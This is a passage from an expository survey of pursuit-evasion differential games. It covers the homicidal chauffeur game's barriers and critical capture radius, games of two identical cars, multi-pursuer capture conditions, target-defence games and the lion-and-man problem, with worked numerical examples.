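A barrier has to be semipermeable, meaning that each player can stop the state from crossing it in one direction. At each of its points, with n a vector perpendicular to the surface, this requires

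min over u, max over ψ of [n · f] = 0,

where f is the velocity of the state. If the car uses its minimising control, no choice by the pedestrian can push the state across in the direction of n. If the pedestrian uses the maximising control, the car cannot push it across the other way. When both play correctly, the state slides along the surface. Researchers still check barriers with this condition. *Three-Dimensional Active Defense of a Surface Target* (2026) applies it to a game among an attacker, a defender and a target, and *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation* (2025) joins semipermeable surfaces into closed barriers for safe motion planning.

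The condition involves only the laws of motion and the limits on the controls, so semipermeable curves exist all over the plane, whatever the capture set. Patsko and Turova (2000) show in *Numerical Solution to the Acoustic Homicidal Chauffeur Game* that every point in the chauffeur game has two or four semipermeable directions. The capture circle determines which of the curves matter.

For the right-hand branch, start at the right end of the usable part, where cos φ = μ, and run the equations backward as in Isaacs' retrograde method. Let τ be the time left until the graze. The car turns hard right, toward the pedestrian, and the pedestrian runs in the direction ψ = φ + τ. The path is

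x(τ) = 1 − cos τ + (l − μτ) sin(φ + τ)

y(τ) = sin τ + (l − μτ) cos(φ + τ).

The vector n along this path is (sin(φ + τ), cos(φ + τ)). With the pedestrian's best choice, n · f comes to

μ − cos(φ + τ) + u[cos(φ + τ) − cos φ].

The bracket is negative until τ reaches 2π − 2φ, so a hard right turn is the car's best choice until then. Setting u = 1 leaves μ − cos φ, which is zero, as required. The left-hand branch is the mirror image.

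Seen from the car, the pedestrian's direction ψ decreases by one radian per unit of time. The car's heading increases at the same rate, so the change in ψ comes only from the car's rotation, and the pedestrian runs in a straight line on the ground.

*The Surveillance-Evasion Game of Degree* also credits Isaacs with a geometric construction of the branch. If a string is wound round a circle of radius μ, centred on the centre of the car's tightest right turn, the end of the taut string traces the barrier as it unwinds.

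### When the two branches touch

From the edge of the capture circle, the right-hand branch first runs forward and inward, toward the line straight ahead of the car. It comes closest to that line when φ + τ = π/2, which means τ = arcsin μ. At that moment

x = 1 − √(1 − μ²) + l − μ arcsin μ

and y = μ. By symmetry, the left-hand branch is equally far from the line on the other side. The two branches just touch when x = 0, and this gives the critical capture radius:

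l = √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1.

If the capture radius is larger, a gap remains between the branches and the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position. If it is smaller, the branches cross in front of the car and close off a region. The car can force capture only if the pedestrian starts inside that region; otherwise the pedestrian can avoid capture indefinitely.

For a pedestrian at half the car's speed, the critical radius is 0.866 + 0.262 − 1, or about 0.128. With a turning radius of 10 metres, this is 1.28 metres. At 0.8 of the car's speed it is about 0.342, or 3.42 metres. For slow pedestrians the formula is close to μ²/2, so halving the pedestrian's speed cuts the critical radius to about a quarter.

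Marchal, in *Analytical Study of a Case of the Homicidal Chauffeur Game Problem*, reached the same bound by extending the Soviet maximum principle to two players. He writes it as cos A + A sin A − 1, where sin A = μ, and gives its value as 0.128 when the evader moves at half the pursuer's speed. He calls the game with a capture radius below this bound the toreador case.

The toreador's manoeuvre gives an independent check that does not use the barrier. Suppose the pedestrian, who runs at 5 metres per second, waits until the car is 5 metres away and pointing straight at them, then runs at a right angle to the car's heading. The car turns toward the pedestrian as hard as it can. After 0.52 seconds it has turned through 30 degrees, moved 5 metres forward and 1.34 metres sideways, and is level with the pedestrian, who has run 2.62 metres. The distance between them is 1.28 metres and about to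 grow, so a car with a smaller capture radius misses.

The pedestrian does best to jump aside when the car is μ turning radii away, which is where the two branches first touch. Jumping earlier gives the car time to follow the turn, and jumping later leaves the pedestrian too little time to move far enough. At 0.8 of the car's speed, the pedestrian waits until the car is 8 metres away. The car then turns through 53 degrees while the pedestrian runs 7.42 metres, and it passes 3.42 metres from the pedestrian.

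Above the critical capture radius, a car that has lined the pedestrian up straight ahead will catch them even if they time their dodge perfectly. The car can always line up this way because it is faster and the field has no edges, so it can drive away until it has room to turn round. With a capture radius of 2 metres and a pedestrian moving at half the car's speed, the gap between the branches is 1.44 metres wide at its narrowest, and the car has to keep the pedestrian inside that gap as it approaches.

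The formula applies to pedestrian speeds up to about 0.9 of the car's speed. Marchal found that barriers start from the ends of the usable part only if μ² + l² is at most 1, and for faster pedestrians the formula gives a critical radius that makes this sum exceed 1.

### A missing lower bound

Authors sometimes leave out the critical radius when they restate the game. Mahapatra and colleagues assume the "classical" range of parameters that Isaacs studied, write it as μ² + l² < 1, and state as a lemma that the capture time is then finite. The inequality ensures only that the barriers exist and does not keep them from closing.

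A car with a turning radius of 10 metres and a capture radius of 1 metre shows the difference. If the pedestrian runs at half the car's speed, μ² + l² is 0.26, well within the stated limit, but l is 0.1, below the critical 0.128. The branches cross 2.67 metres straight ahead of the car, so the car can force capture only from a small patch in front of the capture circle. A pedestrian who starts 5 metres ahead can dodge with 28 centimetres to spare, and do so again whenever the car comes back. The lemma is correct with the lower bound added, and Isaacs' classical range includes that bound.

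In the same paper, Mahapatra and colleagues prove that, for a fixed capture radius, the barriers for two different pedestrian speeds never cross. As a step in the proof, they show that the barrier is the same whether the pedestrian always runs at top speed or can vary their speed up to that maximum. Slowing down therefore does not help a pedestrian escape when the driver knows their top speed, though it can delay capture when the driver has to guess it.

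### Why the car drives away first

Suppose the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position, and the question is how soon. If the pedestrian starts far enough away, the car should turn toward them at full lock until they are straight ahead, then drive straight. The pedestrian should run in a straight line throughout. Mahapatra and colleagues prove that the first part of the car's path is the quickest route to the pedestrian's starting point.

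In one example, the capture radius is 2 metres and the pedestrian, who runs at 5 metres per second, starts 50 metres to the car's right and 10 metres ahead. The car turns right through 90 degrees in 1.57 seconds. It is then facing the pedestrian's starting point from 40 metres away, but the pedestrian has run 7.9 metres past that point, so the gap is 47.9 metres. To bring the pedestrian within the capture radius, the car must close 45.9 metres, which takes 9.2 seconds at a closing speed of 5 metres per second. Capture therefore occurs 10.7 seconds after the start.

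This plan fails if the pedestrian is close beside the car. A pedestrian standing 10 metres to the right is at the centre of the car's tightest right turn, so a car that holds that turn circles them indefinitely without getting closer. A pedestrian who runs at half the car's speed and is within 5 metres of that centre can keep the same position relative to the turning car by running in a circle around it.

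The car has to make room first, so it turns away from the pedestrian and drives off before turning back. The pedestrian's best reply is to run after the car, because it cannot turn back onto someone who stays close behind it. When the car has gained enough distance to turn, the pedestrian flees. The Magnet's newsletter essay *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* quotes Isaacs' 1951 description of this swerve. He already regarded such features as evident at the time.

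In the classical game, the barriers separate positions where the car can catch the pedestrian on its current pass from those where it must swerve first, so the capture time jumps across the barriers.

### Lines where the best play changes

The optimal paths fill the plane in families, and the families meet along singular lines.

A universal line is one that optimal paths join from both sides and then follow. One such line runs straight ahead of the car. Once the pedestrian is on it, both players go straight until capture, so the car's turn rate is zero, between its two extremes. Another covers a limited stretch straight behind the car. When the pedestrian is on that stretch, the car drives directly away and the pedestrian runs after it.

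Farther back on the same axis, the paths separate at what Isaacs called a dispersal line. The car does equally well by turning left or right to come back, and the pedestrian's best direction depends on which way the car turns. This is the same dilemma as at the far side of the circular track. If the barriers cross ahead of the car, a pedestrian at the crossing point has a similar choice and can dodge to either side. Merz, in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, notes that Isaacs discarded the parts of the barriers beyond this point, where the backward equations still produce a curve but the play along it is no longer optimal.

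The equivocal line has no counterpart in one-player problems. It runs from the end of the barrier round toward the back of the car. While the state is on this line, the pedestrian can either keep running straight at the car, which holds the state on the line, or turn and flee. The capture time is the same whenever they switch. The car has to respond to the pedestrian's choice. While the pedestrian keeps coming, it steers at a rate that may lie between its extremes, and when the pedestrian flees, it turns toward them at full lock.

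Marchal derived a differential equation for the equivocal line by requiring that the state stay on the surface formed by the fleeing paths. He then used this line to continue the solution into the region behind the barriers, where he found more singular lines, including switch envelopes and focal lines. Some optimal paths there run along the edge of the capture circle, so the pedestrian touches the circle without being captured. He concluded that a complete analysis needs numerical computation, even for such a simple-looking game.

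### Merz's map of the solutions

Isaacs solved the game for one range of the two parameters. Merz, a doctoral student at Stanford, set out to solve it for all of them, and Yan and colleagues credit his 1971 thesis with the first complete solution. The thesis divides the plane of speed ratios and capture radii into regions with different arrangements of singular lines. Becker and Garcia (2018) put the number of qualitatively different solutions at 20 in their interactive demonstration, *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*. A small change in the pedestrian's speed can therefore change the structure of the best strategy as well as the capture time.

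Decades after the thesis, Coates wrote in *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game* that people in the field often refer to the game although its complete solution "is not readily available". Coates started with two one-player problems and a simpler game of Isaacs', then worked through the range that Isaacs had studied, correcting some common misconceptions along the way. *The Classical Homicidal Chauffeur Game* gives a complete solution for the same range, which Breakwell and Merz had named classical.

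Valerii Patsko and Varvara Turova studied the game numerically. Their method computes the set of states from which the car can force capture within one time step, then within two, and so on. The edge of each set is a front, and the fronts spread out from the usable part. The program stores each front as a chain of points, moves every point backward along its optimal path for one step, and removes the loops that appear where paths cross. The end points of successive fronts trace out a barrier, across which the capture time jumps. Once the fronts pass the far end of a barrier, they bend round it and slowly fill the region behind. The states there are reached last because the car has to swerve and take the long way round to force capture.

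They tested the method on a variant by Pierre Bernhard in which the pedestrian has to move quietly when the car is near. Inside a quiet zone around the car, the pedestrian's top speed is proportional to their distance from the car. In their test, the car has a speed of 1 and a turning radius of 0.8, the quiet zone has a radius of 0.75, and the capture set is a wide, flat rectangle instead of a circle.

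In this variant, safe holes can appear inside the region where the car wins. When the pedestrian's top speed was between 0.65 and 1.37, the fronts from the two sides met and enclosed a pocket, then filled it completely. Between 1.37 and 1.61, they enclosed a pocket but never completely filled it. A pedestrian who starts in the remaining hole can stay there forever, even though the car can catch anyone who starts just outside. Above 1.61, no pocket formed.

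Patsko and Turova explained the holes with semipermeable curves. At some relative positions, a pedestrian who is faster than the car can cancel any move it makes and keep the relative position unchanged. In the ordinary game with a fast pedestrian, these positions form a single lens around the car. The quiet zone removes the middle of the lens because the pedestrian is slow there, and at some speeds this leaves one patch in front of the car and one behind. The pedestrian can force their way into a patch from certain nearby states, and semipermeable curves bound the set of these states. If the set does not touch the capture rectangle, it is a hole.

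This gave them a way to check the program. As the time allowed for capture grows, the computed sets must approach the region that the semipermeable curves enclose. The curves come from the equations of motion, while the program computes its fronts by repeated time steps, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

*Numerical Investigation of the Value Function for the Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* (2009) studies a car that has more control over its motion than the classical one. *Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Patsko and Turova, 2011) surveys the many other modifications. One of these, the surveillance-evasion game, reverses the aim, so that the car tries to keep the pedestrian within range and the pedestrian tries to get out of it.

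### Two cars

If the pedestrian also gets into a car, the evader's heading becomes part of the state. Isaacs posed this game too, but he assumed a faster pursuer and studied only the barrier. Merz solved the case of two identical cars completely, for capture and for capture time. With the speed and turning radius of both cars equal to 1, his equations are

x′ = −σ₁y + sin θ

y′ = −1 + σ₁x + cos θ

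θ′ = −σ₁ + σ₂,

where θ is the evader's heading relative to the pursuer's, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the turn rates of the pursuer and the evader, each between −1 and 1. One parameter remains, the ratio β of the capture radius to the turning radius.

With identical cars, the barrier is closed whatever the capture radius. If the cars start parallel, the evader can copy every turn the pursuer makes, and the distance between them never changes. Capture is possible only from a limited region around the pursuer that depends on the relative heading. Merz found the barrier surface by running the equations backward from every state where the evader would graze the capture circle. As in the chauffeur game, two branches of the barrier meet, but here they meet along a line, and Merz discarded the parts beyond it.

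Two cars that drive straight at each other show how this works. The evader turns hard to one side, and the pursuer turns toward the same side until it points along a tangent to the evader's turning circle. It then drives straight and comes up behind the evader. On the barrier it arrives exactly one capture radius behind, with both cars pointing the same way. Equating the two travel times gives the largest gap from which capture is possible:

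gap = 2 / cos δ, where tan δ − δ = β/2.

For β = 0.5, δ is about 0.82 radians and the gap is about 2.93. With a turning radius of 10 metres and a capture radius of 5 metres, the evader escapes if the cars start more than 29.3 metres apart.

Few games with three state variables and realistic steering have a barrier that can be calculated to any accuracy, which makes this one useful for testing software. Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, turned Merz's solution into an algorithm that computes points on the barrier. At a fixed relative heading, the slice of the barrier consists of half the capture circle and two smooth curves that meet at a sharp corner. To locate the corner, Mitchell's program finds two paths, traced backward in time, that end at the same point, one for each direction of the evader's turn. Each path can have either of two forms. Merz had not explained how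 to choose between them, so the program tries the four combinations until it finds one in which no stage of the chase has a negative duration. It has to solve a pair of trigonometric equations numerically to find the corner, but most other points have explicit formulas.

Mitchell needed the points to check his own solver for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and he published the code so that others could check theirs. The sharp corner makes the test demanding because numerical methods tend to round corners off. He also converted the solution to the evader's point of view, which makes the game a model of aircraft collision avoidance. The barrier then surrounds the relative positions from which a pilot cannot be sure of avoiding the other aircraft.

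A comparison with another program is a weaker test. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, compared a new solver based on random sampling with a standard grid solver on a game between two cars of this type. The overall relative error was 2.4 per cent when the cars had the same heading and about 13 per cent when their headings differed by 90 degrees. In a similar game between two rockets, the errors were largest near the boundary of the usable part, where the value changes fastest. A small error in the value near this boundary can change the computed winner, but an average over the whole state space can hide it. Molu and colleagues therefore recommend naming a winner only where the computed value is farther from zero than the solver's total error bound, and reporting every other state as undetermined.

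## Capture by several pursuers in open space

The pedestrian could escape the chauffeur because the car needed room to turn. If every player can turn instantly and the plane has no edges, the outcome depends only on speeds, starting positions and the capture radius. A single pursuer always catches a slower evader, so the remaining questions are where capture happens and how much a second pursuer speeds it up. An evader as fast as its pursuers escapes unless they surround it, and a faster evader can escape even when surrounded if the capture radius is too small. In this section, capture means reaching the evader's exact position (point capture) unless a capture radius is given.

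### The Apollonius circle

Suppose a pursuer runs at 2 metres per second and an evader at 1, so μ = 0.5, and they start r = 6 metres apart. If both run straight to the same point, they arrive together when the evader's distance to it is μ times the pursuer's. With the evader at the origin and the pursuer at (−r, 0), the points (x, y) with this property satisfy

x² + y² = μ²[(x + r)² + y²].

Collecting terms and completing the square gives

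(x − μ²r/(1 − μ²))² + y² = (μr/(1 − μ²))².

This is the Apollonius circle. Its centre lies μ²r/(1 − μ²) from the evader, on the side away from the pursuer, and its radius is μr/(1 − μ²). In the example, the centre is 2 metres from the evader and the radius is 4 metres, so the circle extends 6 metres from the evader in the direction away from the pursuer and 2 metres towards the pursuer. An evader who flees directly away reaches the farthest point after 6 seconds, at the same time as the pursuer, which has run 12 metres.

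The evader can reach any point inside the circle before the pursuer, whatever the pursuer does. Showing that the pursuer can keep the evader from getting outside is harder, because the evader can change direction at any time. A pursuer who always runs straight at the evader's current position can fail to do this. If the evader in the example runs at a right angle to the line between the players, it covers 4 metres before this pursuer catches it, but the circle is only 3.46 metres away in that direction.

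A pursuer who sees the evader's velocity at every instant can steer for the meeting point and keep capture inside the original circle. Dorothy, Maity and colleagues (2021), in *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games*, proved that a pursuer who sees only positions can do almost as well. Choose any margin δ, however small, and draw a fixed disc with the same centre as the initial circle and a radius larger by δ. The players' positions define a new Apollonius circle at every moment. The pursuer runs at full speed in the direction of

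(R_C − R) r̂ + μy,

where R_C is the radius of the fixed disc, R is the radius of the current circle, r̂ is the unit vector from pursuer to evader, and y is the displacement of the current centre from the original one. The first term points straight at the evader. The second makes the pursuer lean toward the side to which the circle has drifted.

The proof uses the quantity (R_C − R)² − |y|², which is the product of the smallest and largest gaps between the current circle and the edge of the disc. It starts at δ², and under this steering rule no evader can make it fall. The smallest gap therefore stays positive, and the current circle never leaves the disc. The quantity grows at least exponentially but cannot exceed R_C², so capture comes in finite time. With a margin of 10 centimetres in the example, the proof guarantees capture within about 46 seconds. Dorothy and colleagues call this bound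 conservative, and it is meant only to show that the evader cannot delay capture forever.

The evader can thus choose where it is captured, but only inside the initial circle or within δ of it. The theorem does not cover obstacles, players with limited turning, or a positive capture radius. With a capture radius of 1 metre, the circle in the example becomes an oval that extends 5 metres ahead of the evader and 1.67 metres behind it.

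### Two pursuers and one evader

Isaacs posed a game in which two cutters chase a slower fugitive ship. The cutters cooperate to minimise the time to capture, and the ship tries to maximise it. Weintraub and colleagues give a complete solution, in which all three vessels travel in straight lines.

The solution from a given start can be found by testing each of the two pursuers in turn. The test assumes that the evader runs directly away from one pursuer, and compares when each pursuer could intercept it on that line. If the pursuer directly behind the evader could intercept it no later than the other, that pursuer makes the capture alone, and the other cannot speed it up. If neither pursuer passes the test, they capture the evader together. Each pursuer has its own Apollonius circle with the evader, and all three players run to whichever of the circles' two crossing points is farther from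 the evader's starting point, which is the evader's choice.

Suppose the first pursuer starts 6 metres west of the evader, with the same speeds as before. On its own, it makes the capture 6 metres east of the evader's starting point after 6 seconds. A second pursuer of the same speed helps only if it starts less than 12 metres from that capture point:

| Second pursuer's start | Evader's best direction | Time to capture |
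|---|---|---|
| 7 metres west of the evader | East | 6 seconds, by the first pursuer alone |
| 6 metres south | North-east | 5.16 seconds, by both |
| 6 metres east | North or south | 3.46 seconds, by both |

In the last row, the evader is directly between the pursuers and the two crossings are equally far away. Such states form a dispersal surface, where the pursuers have to guess which way the evader will go. Weintraub and colleagues note that the pursuers typically lose almost nothing by guessing wrong, since they can recompute the solution as soon as the evader moves. Weintraub and colleagues also show that everywhere away from this surface, the value is smooth, even at the boundaries between cases, and satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

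They also use this solution in larger games. In an example with five pursuers and three evaders, they compute the capture time for each pair of pursuers against each evader and compare the possible assignments. The best plan sends one pursuer after the first evader and a pair after each of the others, and the last capture comes after 28.46 time units. This method only approximates the full game, because it fixes the teams at the start.

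### Equal speeds and the convex hull

As μ approaches 1, the Apollonius circle grows until it becomes a straight line halfway between the two players. Against a single pursuer of equal speed, the evader can safely reach every point on its own side of that line. Several such pursuers can confine the evader to a bounded region only if they surround it.

If all players have the same top speed, the pursuers can force point capture exactly when the evader starts strictly inside the convex hull of the pursuers' positions (the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them). This is called Pshenichnyi's condition, after the Soviet mathematician Boris Pshenichnyi.

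If the evader is on the edge of the hull or outside it, some line through its position has no pursuers on one side. The evader escapes by running toward the empty side, at a right angle to the line. A pursuer that starts behind the line can never catch up, and one that starts on the line can stay level only by running parallel to the evader.

If the evader is strictly inside the pursuers' convex hull, each pursuer can keep its direction from the evader constant by matching the evader's velocity perpendicular to the line between them and using its remaining speed to close the gap. If all players move at speed w and the evader's heading makes an angle θ with the direction to a pursuer, that gap shrinks at the rate 2w cos θ when θ is less than 90 degrees and otherwise stays the same. Because the pursuers surround the evader, every heading lies within some angle β of the direction to at least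 one of them, with β less than 90 degrees. The directions stay constant, so β does too. The sum of the gaps therefore falls at a rate of at least 2w cos β until a pursuer catches the evader.

For example, suppose three pursuers start 10 metres from the evader, evenly spaced around it, and all four players have a top speed of 2 metres per second. Any direction the evader runs is within 60 degrees of the direction to a pursuer, so the sum of the gaps falls by at least 2 metres per second. The sum starts at 30 metres, so the pursuers capture the evader within 15 seconds.

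This strategy requires the pursuers to know the evader's current velocity. *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (Bopardikar and Suri, 2011) gives them this knowledge by alternating turns, so that the pursuers respond after each of the evader's moves. The paper also studies a harder version, in which k pursuers must reach the evader at the same time and the evader destroys any smaller group that reaches it. Capture is then possible exactly when every line through the evader has at least k pursuers on each side and this would remain true if the evader's position shifted slightly. On a plane, k = 2 requires at least five pursuers.

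Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026), in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, drop the assumption that the pursuers see the evader's heading, and require them to keep the evader inside their convex hull until capture. The evader can leave only across an edge between two neighbouring pursuers. When it reaches an edge, those two must head outward. If all the pursuers have the same speed, the evader stays inside when a weighted average of the sines of the two pursuers' angles to the edge is at least μ, the evader's speed divided by the pursuers'. The pursuer nearer the evader gets more weight. If the evader is as fast as the pursuers, both must run straight outward, which leaves them no speed for closing in.

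Pursuers can meet both requirements when the evader is slower. Patra and colleagues prove that capture takes at most (S − nl)/(n(1 − μ)) time units, where S is the sum of the initial distances, n is the number of pursuers, l is the capture radius and the pursuers' speed is 1. This bound holds however the evader moves. In one test, with three pursuers and an evader at 0.7 of their speed, it was 3.10 seconds, and four simulated evaders that moved in different ways lasted between 1.15 and 1.25 seconds. It is still open whether enough pursuers with large enough capture radii can meet both requirements against an equally fast or faster evader.

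### An evader faster than every pursuer

If the evader is faster, μ is greater than 1 and the Apollonius circle surrounds the pursuer instead, enclosing the points that the pursuer can reach first. From the evader's position, this circle blocks headings up to arcsin(1/μ) to each side of the pursuer. When the evader is twice as fast, each pursuer blocks 60 degrees, so it takes at least six pursuers, spaced evenly around the evader, to block every straight escape. When the evader is 1.5 times as fast, it takes at least five.

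The evader can turn, so blocking every straight path does not guarantee capture. Felix Chernousko proved in 1976 that a faster evader can keep a positive distance from any finite number of slower pursuers, however they are spaced, which makes point capture impossible. *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020) cites a related proof by Ramana that pursuers cannot capture a faster evader from an arrangement called the "perfectly encircled formation".

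A positive capture radius l makes capture possible. If two pursuers are no more than 2l apart, the evader cannot pass between them without coming within l of one of them. When pursuers with this spacing form a ring around the evader and all move inward, the gaps between them shrink, so they catch the evader however fast it is. A ring of radius D needs at least π/arcsin(l/D) pursuers, which is 32 for a ring radius of 10 metres and a capture radius of 1 metre. The evader can still move inside the ring until the pursuers close in. *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game* (2024) uses a stricter spacing in its proof, where three pursuers no more than √3·l apart cover the whole triangle between them.

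Fewer than 32 pursuers may be enough, since they can move to close a gap while the evader runs toward it. If the evader is twice as fast, at least six are still needed. With a capture radius of 1 metre, each pursuer 10 metres away blocks about 71.5 degrees, so five leave almost 3 degrees open. Between 6 and 32 pursuers, the result depends on how they steer.

According to *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, earlier capture guarantees required the pursuers to start at equal angles around the evader. The paper derives sufficient conditions for capture from other starting positions, based on the pursuers' spacing and the speed ratios, and these hold whatever the evader does. It also proposes an encirclement algorithm meant to raise the pursuers' success rate. A high success rate in simulation is weaker evidence than a capture theorem, because an evader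 that was not simulated might still escape.

### Defending a fixed target

In a target-defence game, an attacker (the evader) tries to reach a protected place before a defender (the pursuer) catches it. Target-defence games are reach-avoid games, in which a player tries to reach one set of states while staying out of another.

The theorem of Dorothy and colleagues determines who wins when there is a faster defender, a fixed target and point capture. If any part of the target lies inside or on the initial Apollonius circle, the attacker can run straight there. Otherwise, the defender wins by choosing a margin δ smaller than the distance between the circle and the target. Earlier studies treated different target shapes separately, and *Two-Player Reconnaissance Game with Half-Planar Target and Retreat Regions* (Lee and Bakolas, 2022) groups them into points, lines, circles and general convex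 sets. The circle test applies to all these shapes. It also extends to several defenders, who win if no part of the target lies inside all their circles at once. The defenders don't need to communicate, because each follows its own steering rule.

The steering rule matters most when the attacker threatens two targets. Dorothy and colleagues show that a defender can lose from a winning position by following the natural plan of running toward the meeting point near whichever target is in more danger. The attacker runs straight ahead between the targets, so the defender keeps switching from one side to the other. If the attacker's speed is more than about 0.786 of the defender's, the distance between them grows and the attacker can win.

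When the target is a straight border, the circle also gives the score, which is the attacker's distance from the border at capture. Suppose an attacker and a defender are both 5 metres from the border and 6 metres apart, with μ = 0.5. The circle's centre is then 5 metres from the border and its radius is 4 metres, so the attacker gets within 1 metre of the border before capture. If both had started 4 metres from the border or closer, the attacker would have reached it.

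*Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games* (Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues, 2019) extends this to teams. The attackers try to minimise their total distance from the border at capture, and each aims for the point on its Apollonius circle nearest the border. With two players on each side, the defenders choose whichever of the two possible pairings gives the larger total distance. The state has eight coordinates, too many for most numerical methods, but the solution is an explicit formula. The formula assumes that the defenders can capture every attacker and don't switch opponents during play.

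Lee and Bakolas study an intruder who wants to get as close as possible to the target and then return to a safe zone. Suppose the safe zone has a straight edge, the intruder is 2 metres outside it, and a defender twice as fast is 12 metres outside it on the same perpendicular. The intruder can advance another 2 metres and then run back 4 metres, reaching the edge just as the defender does. In general, the intruder's path bends at its farthest point like light reflected from a mirror, while the defender runs straight to where the intruder will re-enter the safe zone.

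### When the target can move

If the target can also move, it cooperates with the defender against the attacker. One way to find the barrier between positions where the attacker wins and positions where the defending team wins is to assume that the attacker flies straight to the point where it will strike. The barrier then consists of the positions from which the defender intercepts the attacker just in time. *Three-Dimensional Active Defense of a Surface Target* shows that this construction fails if the attacker can strike from a distance.

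In that game, the target moves on a flat surface such as the sea, while the attacker and defender fly above it at equal speeds. The attacker wins by coming within a strike radius R of the target before the defender comes within an interception radius of the attacker. Because the attacker only has to come within R, it can veer away from the defender and still win from some positions that the straight-line construction counts as wins for the defending team.

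The proof checks whether the supposed barrier is semipermeable, as a true barrier must be. If it were, the following expression would be zero:

1 + kc − √[(1 + kc)² + k²(R²/L²)(1 − c²)].

Here L is the attacker's distance from its aim point, c is the cosine of the angle between the attacker's and defender's paths, and k is a weight that depends on the geometry. If R is zero, the expression is zero and the construction is exact. If R is positive, the expression is negative except in special cases, such as parallel paths, so the attacker can push the state across. In one example with a strike radius of 3, the attacker could win against targets in 62.7 per cent of the area examined, while the straight-line construction gave 59.1 per cent. The construction came from games on a plane, where the same objection applies.

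Height also changes what a defender can protect. A defender directly below the attacker can copy its horizontal motion and reverse its vertical motion, so that they meet halfway if the attacker dives. This protects the whole surface if the strike radius R is less than half the total of the two heights and the interception radius. With the attacker at height 2, the defender at height 0.5 and an interception radius of 1, the limit is 1.75, so an attacker with a strike radius of 1.5 cannot hit any target on the surface. A defender almost directly above the attacker confines it to a bounded area, which grows as the defender climbs. Neither result has a counterpart on a plane. The corrected barrier applies only where the optimal paths are straight and the attacker keeps getting closer to the target until interception. The solution for other starting positions is still unknown.

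## Capture in bounded arenas, on grids and on graphs

On an unbounded plane, an evader as fast as its only pursuer escapes by running straight away. The walls of a closed arena cut that run short, but they don't guarantee capture. The outcome also depends on how close the pursuer must get, whether the players move simultaneously or in turns, and whether the arena contains obstacles the evader can run around.

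### The lion and the man

Rado's lion-and-man problem, well known since at least the 1930s, puts a lion and a man in a closed disc, both treated as points with the same top speed. Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009) recount the early attempts in *Lion and Man*. A lion that always runs straight at the man gets arbitrarily close but never reaches him. The lion does better if it goes to the centre and then stays on the line from the centre to the man. If he runs round the edge, the lion traces a semicircle whose radius is half the disc's and meets him after a quarter of a lap.

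This plan also brings the lion close to a man who leaves the edge. Let the disc have radius R and both players speed 1, with the lion at distance ρ from the centre and the man at distance r on the same radius. The lion needs a sideways speed of at most ρ/r to stay on the man's radius. That leaves an outward speed of at least √(1 − ρ²/r²), which is no less than √(l/R) while the gap between them is l or more. The lion can't move outward by more than R, so the gap must fall below l within R√(R/l) time units, and the lion therefore wins with any positive capture radius. In a disc of radius 10 metres, with both running at 2 metres per second, a lion that starts from the centre gets within 10 centimetres of the man in at most 50 seconds and within a millimetre in at most 500.

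People long believed that the same-radius plan guaranteed exact contact, until Abram Besicovitch found in 1952 that the man can survive forever. The man runs in a series of straight steps, each at a right angle to his radius at the start of the step and away from the lion's side. He is nearer than the lion to every point on the step, so the lion cannot catch him there. By Pythagoras, a step of length t raises his squared distance from the centre by t². Steps proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have infinite total length, but the sum of their squares is finite, so he can run forever without reaching the wall.

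In the 10-metre disc, a man who starts 6 metres from the centre can take steps of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 metres and so on without ever going more than 9.8 metres from the centre. No real runner could do this for long, because surviving one minute at 2 metres per second takes about 270 million steps, the last about 22 nanometres long. Hallard Croft proved that the lion can catch the man if there is a limit on how sharply the man's path can bend, and that two lions can catch any man in a disc.

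Alternating moves also let the lion win. Suppose the players take turns moving up to 1 metre in the same disc, and the lion starts at the centre. The lion stays nearer the centre than the man, so when he steps sideways, it needs less than a metre to return to the line from the centre to the man and uses the rest of its move to advance along that line. Each reply either captures the man or raises the lion's squared distance from the centre by at least 1 square metre, so capture takes at most 100 replies. The man can still shorten his steps, but the lion's steps stay a full metre long. *A discrete-time pursuit-evasion game in convex polygonal environments* (Casini, Criscuoli and Garulli, 2019) adapts the lion's plan to convex polygons by updating the centre during play. Its strategies guarantee exact capture in finite time and give an upper bound on the time left at each move.

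### When both players can win

Besicovitch's strategy guarantees that the man survives, but Bollobás and colleagues found that this alone does not prove that the lion has no winning strategy. Their strategies, like those of Elliott and Kalton, are non-anticipative rules for replying to the opponent's path. Playing two such strategies against each other requires a pair of paths in which each is the correct reply to the other, and such a pair may not exist.

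In the disc, there is a play in which both players follow their strategies, because Besicovitch's man commits to his movement for a definite time at each step. His first step determines the lion's reply during that step, the lion's new position determines the man's second step, and so on. The man survives this play, so the lion's strategy was not a winning one. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) calls a strategy like the man's locally finite. The lion's plan of staying on the same radius as the man is not locally finite, because it responds to him continuously.

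Bollobás and colleagues constructed other arenas where the lion has a strategy that catches every man by a fixed time, while the man has a strategy that survives every lion. They also constructed one where neither side has a winning strategy when two lions chase one man. A compulsory reaction delay would remove the paradox, but it would also rule out natural strategies such as "aim for the man".

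"Lion and Man—Can Both Win?" proves that at least one player has a winning strategy if the game has a deadline and the arena is compact, which for a region of the plane means closed and bounded. The proof approximates the continuous game by one in which the players take turns to run for a short time ε. This game has finitely many moves, so it can be solved backward from the last move, and exactly one player has a winning strategy. Bollobás, Leader and Walters could not extend the result to unlimited time, because surviving any given deadline is weaker than surviving forever. Their example is an arena of dead-end corridors of lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, joined at one point. A man at the junction can outlast any deadline by choosing a long enough corridor, but the lion follows him in and catches him at the end.

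### The lady in the lake

A lady swims in a circular lake while a man who cannot swim runs along the shore. She escapes if she lands before he reaches the landing point, because on land she outruns him. Here μ is her swimming speed divided by his running speed, and R is the radius of the lake.

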